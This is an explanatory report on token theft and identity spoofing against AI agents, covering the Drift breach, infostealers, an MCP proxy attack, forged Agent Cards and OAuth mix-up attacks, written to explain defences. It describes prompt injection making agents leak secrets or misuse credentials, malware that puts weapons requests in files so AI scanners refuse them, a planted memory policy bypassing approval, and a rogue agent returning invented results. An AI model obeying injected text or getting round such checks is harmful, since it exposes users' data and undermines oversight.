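# Token theft and identity spoofing against AI agents, and what sender-constrained tokens can stop

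## How an AI agent proves its identity to a service

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next action, then carries it out by calling other software, such as a calendar, a code repository or a company's support desk. Those services hold private data, so they require a credential. Usually the credential is a token, a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to each request. Most such tokens work for anyone who has a copy. An attacker who finds one in a log file can use it from a different computer, and the service will treat the attacker's requests as the agent's.

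Before AI agents came along, engineers could already counter token theft by tying a token to a secret cryptographic key, so that it was useless to anyone who couldn't also prove they held the key. How much this helps depends on what the attacker already has and how credentials move between systems.

### From the user's question to the ticket

When someone asks a support assistant what the customer in ticket 4127 is unhappy about, the "agent" that reads the ticket is really a model, the agent software and a tool working together. The model only takes in text and produces text. The agent software is ordinary code around the model that handles all contact with the outside world. A tool is a function that this code can run when the model's output calls for it, such as the one that fetches the ticket.

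*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an AI agent works. The software sends the model whatever context it has, including the user's question, standing instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results. The model returns output that selects a tool. The software calls the tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the process until the task is done. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, so it is not yet binding. One of its rules is that the model must have no access to the agent's credentials. Otherwise, an attacker could use prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions, to get the model to output a token.

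In this example the assistant reaches the ticket service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. The application contains an MCP client, and the service runs an MCP server that offers the tools. MCP is very common, with close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits a month, according to the announcement of the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though that figure doesn't measure the number of users.

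MCP bases its permissions on OAuth 2.0, the usual way to let one application act for a person inside another without learning that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here the user. The client is the application that requests access on the user's behalf, here the agent software. The resource server holds the data and accepts or refuses requests for it, here the ticket server. The authorization server issues the tokens, and may or may not belong to the same company as the ticket server.

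Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) fits these roles together for an agent roughly as follows.

1. The client calls the ticket server without a token. The server refuses and points the client to a document that lists its authorization server.
2. The client fetches that document, then the authorization server's own description of itself, and picks the client ID under which it will introduce itself.
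3. The client makes up a random secret and keeps it. It opens the user's browser at the authorization server and sends along the address of the ticket server and a hash of the secret, which is a fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original.
4. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short code.
5. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.
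6. The client repeats its first request, this time with the access token. The ticket server checks that the token is valid, that it has not expired, that it names this server as its audience and that it covers reading tickets. Then it sends the ticket.

The agent software passes the ticket's text to the model, the model writes an answer, and the user sees two sentences about a late delivery.

An access token grants a limited set of permissions, called its scope, for a limited time. The sample token in the OAuth standard for bearer tokens lasts one hour. When an access token expires, the client can use a refresh token to get a new one without involving the user. Hardt specified that refresh tokens go only to the authorization server, never to resource servers, so fewer machines see them. But a stolen refresh token is more useful to a thief than a stolen access token, because the thief can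 keep using it to get new access tokens after the first has expired.

Some agents have no user to send to a browser. A nightly job that sorts new tickets can request a token in its own name, but it must authenticate to the authorization server with its own credential. If a tool such as the ticket server needs to call another service, it can use token exchange, trading the agent's token for one that suits that service. Kasselman and colleagues describe forwarding the agent's token instead as an anti-pattern.

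Many services instead use an API key, a fixed string that a developer copies from a settings page into the agent's configuration. Kasselman and colleagues also call static API keys an anti-pattern because they convey no identity, usually last a long time, and are inconvenient to replace. MCP allows them because its authorization rules are optional. For a server that communicates with the client through the local machine's input and output streams, the specification's guidance is to take credentials from the environment. In practice, the credential is often an API key in an environment variable that any program running under the same account may be able to read.

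### What the ticket server actually learns

In step 6, the client puts the access token in a request header, after the word "Bearer". MCP requires that header on every request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the companion standard on bearer tokens (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in every way any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. An API key works the same way.

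A token can name both the user and the agent, and Kasselman and colleagues want resource servers to use both names when deciding on access. A valid token identifies the party to which the authorization server issued it, but not the party that sent the request. The ticket server treats them as the same party, so a thief can use a stolen token to impersonate the agent.

Steps 3 to 5 are more secure. An attacker who intercepts the short code in the browser can't redeem it, because the secret this requires hasn't left the client. OAuth then exchanges the code for an access token that lacks this protection. The code is protected because, unlike the token, it passes through the browser. But an agent sends the token with every request, so the token has many more chances to leak.

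Closing the gap requires public-key cryptography. A private key is a large secret number, and its owner can give the matching public key to anyone. The owner signs a message with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce it without the private key. The owner can therefore prove possession of the private key without sending it, whereas a bearer token has to be sent each time it is used. A certificate is a document that links a public key to a name and is signed by an authority the recipient already trusts.

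TLS, the protocol behind addresses that start with "https", already uses both. When the client connects to the ticket server, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The client now knows that it has reached the real owner of that web address, and encryption hides the rest of the conversation, token included, from anyone on the network between them. In ordinary TLS, however, the proof runs one way. The server learns nothing about who the client is, which is why the client has to send a token at all. (In mutual TLS the client presents a certificate and proves possession of a key as well.)

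Unlike a bearer token, a sender-constrained token requires such a proof. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the IETF's current security advice for OAuth, defines it as a token that a recipient accepts only if the sender demonstrates knowledge of a certain secret. In the methods the document recommends, the secret is a private key. It says that authorization servers and resource servers should constrain access tokens this way to stop the misuse of stolen ones. In these documents, "should" is weaker than "must" because it allows exceptions.

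### Why agents raise the stakes

Ordinary web applications have leaked bearer tokens for years, but agents change how many tokens there are, how valuable each one is, and how long a thief can use one unnoticed.

An agent becomes more useful as it reaches more services, so the number of credentials it holds grows. An assistant that reads tickets, checks orders, searches a wiki and sends email needs a credential for each. *TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls across several services with no person involved, and that agents run for hours or days. It adds that a replayed token produces traffic much like the agent's own, since both are automated. The paper argues for its own binding method and gives no measurements, so these points are reasoning, not evidence of how often any of this happens. Most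 of the reasoning still holds, because agents can run overnight when nobody is watching.

Tokens also become more powerful over long runs. The Agentic AI Foundation observes that an agent's task may need more privileges as new information turns up. Under MCP, the client then asks for a new token that covers the new permission and those it requested before. For example, an agent that starts a run with permission to read tickets may finish with a token that also lets it edit and close them.

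An agent can also delegate part of its work to another agent, commonly through the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills, its address and the authentication it requires, and other agents send it tasks. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to its *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Under an older version of A2A's documentation, the client obtains credentials outside the protocol and sends them in ordinary HTTP headers, for example as a bearer token or an API key.

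The support agent might pass a refund to a billing agent, which then calls a payments agent. Krishnan and colleagues describe how each hop in such a chain can produce a new bearer token, giving attackers another credential to steal. They add that a single compromise exposes all the tokens downstream of it.

### Theft, spoofing and five kinds of attacker

Theft here means using a real credential that belongs to someone else, as in the 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft. Spoofing means posing as another party, with or without a real credential. An attacker who sets up a counterfeit ticket server is spoofing, and this leads to theft if an agent connects to the server and sends it a token.

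TLS offers limited protection against a counterfeit server because it proves that the server owns its address, but not that the client has the right address. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that OAuth originally assumed clients knew their servers' addresses at deployment, so a TLS check was enough. Many clients now find their servers while running, as in steps 1 and 2 above.

What an attacker can do next depends on what they control. Five cases cover most of the ground:

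1. The attacker has a copy of the token, perhaps from a log or a misdirected request, and nothing else of the agent's.
2. The attacker has the token and the private key, for instance because both sat in the same stolen backup.
3. The attacker can run code on the agent's machine. This attacker may not need to copy anything, since the machine can make requests with the token and key where they are.
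4. The attacker can influence the model's instructions only. A customer who hides commands in the text of a ticket is in this position: no files, no keys, but an agent with valid credentials that may do as the text directs.
5. The attacker controls a server or the token issuer. A hostile ticket server sees every token that clients send it, and a hostile authorization server can simply make new ones.

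An attacker can move between these cases. Krishnan and colleagues warn that an injected prompt can make an agent leak its token through a tool call or a log, which turns the fourth attacker into the first. Keeping credentials away from the model, as Kasselman and colleagues demand, blocks the most direct route, but the agent can still use those credentials itself to fetch another customer's ticket and send it to the wrong person.

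Lodderstedt and colleagues list four kinds of OAuth attacker: people who run malicious websites, control the network, can read the messages of the login step, or acquire an access token. The last group overlaps with the first case here, and with the fifth when a compromised resource server leaks the token. The list does not include stolen private keys or commands hidden in a support ticket.

A sender-constrained token is bound to a key, so by definition it should be useless to an attacker who has only a copy of the token. It is much less clear from the definition whether this binding stops the other four attackers, and an agent may well face all of them.

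## How agents' tokens are stolen

The authorization server issues a token, the client stores it and sends it to a service with every request, and software along the way may log it. Thieves have taken tokens at most of these points. A stolen access token may work for an hour, while the secret an application uses to request tokens works until the owner notices the theft and replaces it.

| Credential | What a thief can do with it | What shuts the thief out |
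|---|---|---|
| Access token | Call the services that the token covers | Expiry or revocation |
| Refresh token | Get new access tokens, though a client with its own secret normally has to present that too | Revocation |
| API key | Whatever the key permits, often with no end date | Replacing the key at the service |
| Client secret | Request tokens in the application's own name | Replacing the secret and revoking the tokens that the thief got with it |
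| Session cookie | Use a website as the logged-in user | Ending the session |
| Private key | Pass as the key's owner, and use any stolen token bound to that key | Replacing the key and rejecting the old one |

A session cookie is a string that a website gives a browser after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. It isn't an OAuth token, but it usually works for anyone who has a copy.

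### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer and sales records. Each connection gives Drift an OAuth token for that company's data. Salesloft, which sells Drift, held all its customers' tokens in one place.

According to incident updates on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attack began on GitHub, where the company kept its source code. Between March and June 2025, an intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that run in a repository. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March. It found that the intruder had used Salesloft's personal access tokens, a type of bearer credential issued by GitHub, to look for secrets,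 and had stolen source code and secrets stored in environment variables.

The intruder then entered Drift's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service, and took the customers' OAuth tokens. The intruder may have used one of the secrets from GitHub to get into the AWS account, but that is a guess. It is also unclear how the intruder first got into GitHub. CyberScoop noted after Salesloft's September update that the company had not explained this.

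According to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruder then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder first counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then fetched the records themselves. One query requested the names, email addresses, phone numbers and last logins of active users, and another requested up to 10,000 support cases at a time.

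The intruder searched this data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's researchers concluded that harvesting credentials was the campaign's main purpose. Support cases are a sensible place to look because people paste error messages and configuration files into them. A stolen token for reading support cases can therefore lead to credentials for systems that the chat agent never accessed.

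On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email, and that someone had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The risk was therefore not limited to customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, as Salesloft had indicated. Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as possibly compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

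Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed harm by early September. The damage varied widely. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that the intruder hadn't reached its Salesforce data, but that the Drift Email connection had exposed one email account.

The thief held both access tokens and refresh tokens. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens itself by replacing the client keys it managed. It could not do this for customers who had connected Drift with an API key, so it told them to revoke the key at each outside service.

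Nothing tied the tokens to Drift's own servers. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of internet addresses. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues linked to the theft, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the other two belonged to DigitalOcean and AWS. A service that checked the source address could have caught the misuse. Binding the tokens to Drift's private keys might also have stopped it, provided the keys weren't stored in the same AWS account as the tokens.

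### Files on a developer's machine

Coding agents often keep their tokens on the developer's computer. After a developer approves a connection to an MCP server, the client stores the token so that the developer doesn't have to log in again at every start. According to Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores both this token and the refresh token unencrypted in a settings file in the user's home folder.

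A program running under the developer's account can normally read that file, so a thief who copies it gets an access token to use immediately and a refresh token to obtain new ones later. The access token carries every permission that the MCP server asked for at login. In Mitiga's example, the token for a connection to Atlassian covered both the issue tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence. API keys in configuration files and private keys saved as ordinary files can be stolen the same way. Mitiga is a security company and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the basic risk of storing credentials in plaintext doesn't depend on its judgement.

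Infostealers, programs that copy credentials from personal computers, are common, and many aren't aimed at AI tools in particular. They affected Claude users in August 2026. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) quotes an email in which Anthropic told affected customers that someone was using common infostealers to steal Claude login sessions. The attacker then used those sessions to run Claude at the victims' expense. Some victims may have noticed their usage limits refilling and then draining while they weren't using the service.

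*Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) quotes more of the email. Anthropic identified five malware families on Windows, including Vidar, Lumma and RedLine, and one on a small number of Macs. It said this general-purpose malware typically comes with an unofficial download or malicious app and copies saved passwords, browser cookies and credentials for other local applications. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game.

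The attacker in this case held a session cookie. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because it protects the login and the browser receives the cookie afterwards. Anthropic signed the affected users out and refunded unauthorized charges. It also removed their saved payment cards, because a thief with a live session can spend money as well as use up an allowance. Paid plans can include prepaid credits, and Malwarebytes notes that a thief could trigger further purchases if automatic top-up is switched on.

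Signing a user out invalidates the stolen cookie but leaves the malware in place. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* points out that the same attacker can then steal the new cookie the browser gets at the next login. Anthropic therefore told users to remove the malware first. The company reported stolen usage, but a hijacked account may also hold private conversations and connections to other services, so the cookie could be worth more than the computing time.

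The "s1ngularity" malware used AI command-line tools that its victims had already installed to search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims, according to Microsoft.

A criminal group known as TeamPCP targets developers and their coding agents more deliberately. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) summarises Google's findings on the group. TeamPCP has published copies of real MCP servers with malware added, and has put malicious code in GitHub repositories that coding assistants download. Its credential stealer, DUSTMAKER, hides files in the project folders of Claude Code and Cursor, another AI coding tool, where they look like ordinary clutter. Some of the malware contains requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that an AI security scanner will refuse to process the file and miss the malicious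 code below them. The group then sells the credentials or works with ransomware and extortion gangs, according to *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026).

### Traffic sent through the attacker's proxy

A thief who copies a token from a file loses access when the owner replaces the token. In May 2026, Mitiga demonstrated how an attacker could keep getting the replacements.

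The attack begins when a developer installs a software package that contains the attacker's code. During installation, this code edits the Claude Code settings file. It marks certain folders as trusted, so Claude Code can run commands from projects in those folders without asking the developer for approval. It also arranges for the address of an MCP server to change. In Mitiga's test, the new address led to a proxy, a program that can read the traffic it forwards.

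When Claude Code next opened a session, it connected to the proxy, which relayed the traffic to Atlassian and back. The proxy's address was the one in Claude Code's settings, so there was no mismatch for it to detect. Atlassian received a valid OAuth login, and the tools worked as the developer expected, but the proxy could read the bearer token in the header of each request.

Rotating a token, or replacing it with a new one, is the usual response to a suspected theft, but it fails here because the client receives the new token through the same proxy. Correcting the server's address helps only briefly because a script planted by the attacker changes it back whenever Claude Code starts. Defenders have to remove the script and repair the settings before they rotate any tokens.

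So the attacker has the current access token and a way to capture the next one. The attacker's code can presumably also read the store that holds the refresh token.

Mitiga then asked Claude to use the captured token, and Claude logged in to Atlassian and retrieved recent Jira tasks. Atlassian's log showed the real user and an IP address registered to Anthropic, as a company that uses Claude Code would expect. The IP address check that might have exposed the Drift thief would not flag this login.

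Mitiga reported the attack to Anthropic on 10 April 2026, and Anthropic ruled it out of scope two days later. Mitiga explains the decision by noting that an attacker who can already run code on the machine can do many things, and that the user has to consent first. It calls the decision defensible on those terms.

Anthropic has a point, because an attacker who can run code under the developer's account can read the developer's files, change programs and watch what they do, and one application may not be able to prevent this. But ordinary malicious packages tend to take what they can find during installation and then stop, while this one leaves behind a redirection that still works after the standard clean-up. That seems worth fixing even if the attacker had to get onto the machine some other way. Keeping the trust settings and server addresses out of a file that any of the user's programs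 can edit would make the attack harder. Mitiga demonstrated the technique on its own accounts, so its post is evidence that the attack works, but not that criminals have used it.

### Logs, crash dumps and memory

Software that records whole requests also records the access tokens in their headers. Engineers turn on this kind of logging to find faults, then copy the logs into monitoring systems and support tickets. Agent runs also produce transcripts, which may include the results of every tool call. If a tool prints its configuration when it fails, the transcript may contain an API key.

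A thief who reads a request log is likely to find access tokens and API keys. Many of the access tokens will have expired, particularly if the log is a few days old, but an API key may work for years. Refresh tokens should be rarer, since only a log of traffic to the authorization server would contain them. Private keys aren't sent over the network, so a request log shouldn't contain any.

A crash dump may give a thief both a sender-constrained token and the private key needed to use it. When a program fails, the system may save a copy of its memory for engineers to examine. The program needs its tokens in memory to send them, and it needs its private key there too unless separate hardware does the signing.

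An attacker who can already run code on a machine can take tokens from its memory without waiting for a crash. Pellera (2026), a security vendor, reports that on 11 May TeamPCP extracted OIDC tokens from the memory of GitHub Actions runners, the machines that run a repository's automated jobs. A job uses an OIDC token to prove its identity to another service, such as the registry where a project publishes its software. The group used the tokens to compromise packages belonging to TanStack, UiPath and Mistral AI. The tokens were temporary credentials, so Pellera's statement that TeamPCP did this "without stealing a single credential" is true only if "credential" means a stored password or key.

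This case weakens a common argument for short-lived tokens. A project that uses them has no permanent publishing key to steal, which is an improvement. But TeamPCP was on the machine while the job was running and the token was valid, and a short lifetime offers little protection against a thief who uses the token immediately.

### Secrets in code repositories

Developers sometimes write a key into a program to test it, then save the program to a shared repository. The repository keeps earlier versions, so the key can still be found there after the line is deleted. After the Drift theft, Salesloft replaced secrets found in its code and added tools to keep new ones out.

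Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reports that attackers searched GitHub for OAuth application secrets using ARTEX, an AI-powered framework for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission). With such a secret, an attacker could take over the application and act within its tenant, the part of a cloud service that belongs to one organisation. The attackers' AI agents then used the compromised applications to take various further actions inside the victim organisations.

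The attackers held client secrets, which let them request new tokens from the real authorization server, as the legitimate clients do. The server issues genuine tokens because the requests contain the right secret. Revoking those tokens achieves little while the secret still works. Even requiring tokens to be bound to a key might not help if the server lets the thief supply the key.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (25 November 2026) names six groups that have abused the framework, including Salt Typhoon, which Microsoft links to China, and Onyx Sleet, which it links to North Korea. Microsoft says the groups use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. Searching public code for passwords is an old technique, and agents mainly add speed and the ability to go straight from finding a secret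 to using it.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, describes an attacker, apparently motivated by money, who took thousands of credentials in under six hours. The intrusion happened in the second quarter of the year, according to CyberInsider. The attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure, then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions into a system for finding vulnerable targets and collecting their credentials.

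The agents followed instructions in text files. Riley reports that they handled errors and switched internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the first victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate. ITPro writes that the six hours included planning and building the campaign as well as running it. The Hacker News specifies that the stolen credentials were third-party credentials, so the attacker mostly used the first victim's cloud account as a base for stealing from others. The word "credentials" could cover passwords, API keys and tokens.

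A person still broke in first and chose to do all this. Riley adds that Google had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. But attacks can outpace defenders even without full autonomy. In the Drift case, 12 days passed between the first known use of the stolen tokens and their revocation. Revoking them twenty times faster would still have been too slow to interrupt a six-hour campaign.

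### Credentials that a model discloses

An attacker who uses prompt injection may get a credential just by asking the model for it. *Threat Research*, a paper from the identity company Okta (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), compares this to social engineering, in which attackers talk people into giving up their passwords.

Kasselman and colleagues' rule that the model must not have access to credentials is meant to prevent this, but leaving keys out of what the agent software sends to the model may not be enough to follow it. If the software also gives the model a tool that reads files or runs commands, the model can use that tool to obtain any key in a file or environment variable the tool can read.

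Automated jobs in code repositories are especially exposed because they often hold powerful secrets and process text from strangers. In *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (5 June 2026), Microsoft reported that Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the coding agent inside a repository's workflows, could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub.

A thief can steal only the secrets the workflow holds, such as an API key for the model, a token for the repository or the client secret of another application. A private key stored as text is no safer, since a model can repeat it as easily as a password. The agent also has to send the secret where the attacker can read it, for example in a public comment, a web request or a log. Limiting those outlets helps even after the agent has read the secret.

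It is hard to say how often attackers succeed this way. Microsoft reports that identity and credential abuse made up 10% of the attack activity it observed against AI workloads on Azure, its cloud service. Malicious link injection accounted for 52%, jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules) for 16%, and abuse of tools and agents for 12%. These figures measure activity, not successful thefts, and an attack that begins with an injected link might well lead to a stolen token. Asking a person to approve risky actions isn't a complete defense. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, found that a policy planted in an agent's memory could bypass the approval step.

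## How agents, clients and servers are impersonated

An attacker can sometimes get a credential without breaking in, by posing as a party that the agent or its user already trusts. That party could be the server the agent wants to reach, the application the user means to approve, the authorization server or another agent.

Certificates are the usual defence against impersonation, but a valid certificate proves only that its holder controls a name, such as the web address tickets.example.com. The holder may still be dishonest, or may not be the party the user had in mind. Several of the attacks below succeed even when every certificate is valid.

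### False MCP servers

An attacker can pose as the ticket server by registering a similar address, obtaining a certificate for it and running an MCP server there. If a user pastes that address into the agent's settings, the client's TLS check succeeds.

The false server receives whatever the agent sends in its tool calls, which might include customer records. It may also receive an access token, but the token's audience is the lookalike address, so the genuine ticket server should reject it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, this protection works only if the authorization server can tie tokens to an audience.

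An agent can also run the wrong server's tool even when all its connections go to the correct addresses. Suppose the support assistant uses a ticket server and a weather server, and both offer a tool called "get_ticket". The agent software needs some rule for choosing between them. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) measures how often tools from the wrong provider ran under several such rules, and traces the problem to MCP's lack of a mandatory check that ties a tool to its provider's identity. Certificates don't prevent this mistake, because both servers have valid ones for their own names and the agent software chooses the wrong tool after it has connected.

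### False Agent Cards

Before an A2A agent delegates a task, its software typically fetches an Agent Card from a fixed path on each candidate agent's domain and passes the card's free text to the model, which chooses one of the candidates.

Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, describe a forgery in which the attacker publishes an agent card on a misspelled version of a known domain, and a client that trusts the card sends its tasks to the attacker's agent. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe a worse case, in which the attacker takes over a legitimate domain and replaces the card there. A certificate check would expose neither attack, because the first attacker has a valid certificate for the misspelled domain and the second controls the legitimate one.

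Version 1.0 of A2A also lets publishers sign their cards, though signatures are optional. In the procedure the Agentic AI Foundation describes for checking them, the signature identifies a key and gives an address for fetching it. A forger can therefore sign a false card with a new key, give an address they control, and pass the check. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the client needs its own policy on which signers to accept. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven flaws in the A2A specification, including a gap in how clients come to trust signing keys.

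Even a signature from the right key shows only who published the card. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that fully follows the protocol but advertises skills it doesn't have. It receives a task with confidential data, copies the data and returns invented results, all without triggering a protocol error. They suggest that a third party could vouch for an agent's skills, although this wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves once it is running.

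Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for Agent Cards at 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. Two reviewers classified the cards separately, agreed on 300 and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, which was closer to spam than to theft, advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein that "should be the top recommendation". But the reviewers saw only the text of each card, and a careful impersonator would copy the original's text, so the survey can't show how many of these agents were genuine.

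The same team tested whether language models could spot manipulated cards. They made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign cards, with changes such as hidden instructions, false skills and misleading addresses. The best model caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5, which agreed best with the reviewers, caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the benign cards, which would make it a poor automatic filter.

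### False clients

An MCP client often has to connect to an authorization server that has no record of it. For this case MCP recommends a client ID metadata document, a short public file with the application's name and the return addresses to which the browser may deliver login codes. The file's web address serves as the client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check that the file contains this client ID and lists the return address given in the login request.

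A client ID that is a public web address doesn't prove who sent it, because anyone can copy it. If the genuine application is a website, an impostor can start a login with its client ID, but the return address makes the browser deliver the code to the genuine website.

Desktop applications often receive the code at "localhost", a name that on any computer refers to that computer itself. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, the proposal that brought these files into MCP, described how an attacker could exploit this:

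1. The attacker's program starts a login with the genuine application's client ID.
2. It listens on the localhost port that the genuine application uses.
3. The user approves the request, and the browser delivers the code to the attacker's program.

The authorization server fetches the right file and the user sees the right name, so neither is likely to notice the attack. The random secret that protects the code in an ordinary login doesn't help, because the attacker's program started the login and generated the secret. The attacker needs a program on the user's computer. An attacker who has one may be able to steal existing tokens anyway, but this method also yields a new token, possibly for a service the user has never connected.

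The Model Context Protocol specification acknowledges that metadata documents can't prevent this impersonation by themselves. Authorization servers must show the user the hostname of the return address, and they should add a warning if the document lists only localhost addresses. The warning probably won't help much, because the genuine application triggers it too.

When the authorization server fetches the file, it checks the site's certificate. This establishes that the file came from the domain's owner, but not that the owner's application sent the login request. To prove that, the application needs a private key. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the IETF draft that defines these files, recommends that clients able to keep a private key use it to authenticate and publish the matching public key in the file. A website can keep the private key on its own server,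 but a desktop application that ships with the same key in every copy can't hide it from the people who download it.

Carleton and Parecki suggest that an application's developer could run a server that signs short-lived statements for genuine copies of the application. They concede that an attacker could relay requests to that server. They reject mutual TLS because authorization servers would have to trust an authority that issues client certificates, which they consider impractical in an open ecosystem.

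Parecki and Smith also warn about expired domains. If a developer lets a domain lapse, its next owner can get a valid certificate for it, publish a new file at the old address, and take over the client's identity. If the authorization server notices new keys in the file, the draft lets the server's operator decide whether to revoke the client's tokens.

### False authorization servers and the mix-up attack

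In a mix-up attack, a client sends an authorization code from an honest authorization server to a dishonest one. OAuth specialists have known about the risk since 2016. Lauber argues in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* that it matters more for MCP, because clients deal with many authorization servers that they often don't know in advance.

The attack requires a client that uses more than one authorization server and receives all its codes at the same return address. Lauber's example has an honest server called Guinea Pig and an impostor called Gu1nea P1g, which appears on the list that an MCP server gives to clients. The attack then proceeds as follows.

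1. The user or the client picks Gu1nea P1g, and the client opens the browser there.
2. Gu1nea P1g redirects the browser to Guinea Pig with a request that appears to come from the client.
3. The user sees Guinea Pig's real approval page and approves.
4. Guinea Pig sends the code to the client's usual return address.
5. The client has Gu1nea P1g on record for this login, so it sends the code there, along with the secret needed to redeem it.
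6. Gu1nea P1g redeems the code at Guinea Pig, keeps a copy of the access token and passes the token to the client.

The agent then works normally, with a real token for the right account. A certificate check passes because the client is connected to the server it chose, and that server is using its own name.

The July 2026 revision of MCP added a defence proposed in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026). An authorization server should now include its own identifier in the response that carries the code. The client records the identifier it expects before opening the browser, and must stop if the one in the response doesn't match exactly. In the example, the client expects Gu1nea P1g but the response names Guinea Pig, so the client never sends the code to the attacker.

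Another OAuth remedy is to use a different return address for each authorization server. Lauber rejected this for MCP because a client's metadata document is a fixed file and can't list an address for every server the client might connect to.

Clients must check any issuer identifier they receive, but this check still has a gap because MCP only recommends that authorization servers send one. Under MCP, clients are to reject a response without an identifier only if the server they chose had announced that it would send one. In a mix-up, the client chose the attacker's server, which can leave out that announcement. The client is therefore safe only if the honest server sends its identifier. Parecki and Smith's November draft requires servers that follow it to send the identifier, and MCP's maintainers expect to add the same requirement in a future revision.

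The check also doesn't stop ordinary phishing. Gu1nea P1g could skip the redirect and show the user a copy of Guinea Pig's login page. The response would then carry the identifier the client expected, because it would come from the server the client chose.

A false authorization server might also try to collect the client's own secret. MCP now requires clients to store each secret under the name of the server that issued it and never to present it to another server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists this rule and the issuer check among six changes to authorization in the July revision, all based on established OAuth practice.

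### Which agent is calling

Suppose a service receives a token with Maria's name and permission to read tickets. The request could come from Maria's support assistant, her coding agent or a thief, and the service can't tell which. A token that also names the client application narrows this down, but thousands of running copies of that application may share one client ID. One copy may be summarising tickets as Maria asked while another follows instructions hidden in a ticket, and the service's log will show the same user and application for both.

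*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) also criticizes conventional tokens for recording what the holder may do but not which agent may do it, when or for what task. It lists three threats to the tokens users issue to delegate authority to agents. In tampering, an attacker alters the token on its way from the user to the agent or the service. In identity spoofing, an attacker invents a user or agent ID and presents a token as if it came from a trusted party. In instance spoofing, an attacker takes a genuine token from a valid user and applies it to a different delegation, with another agent or user.

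For example, Maria might authorize a refund agent to refund one order. A program that makes up an agent ID and forges a matching token commits identity spoofing, and checking the token's signature should catch it. A program that uses Maria's real token on behalf of another agent commits instance spoofing, and the signature check passes. "Instance" here means a particular act of delegation, not a running copy of a program. Using a token meant for one copy with another would also count if each copy had its own ID.

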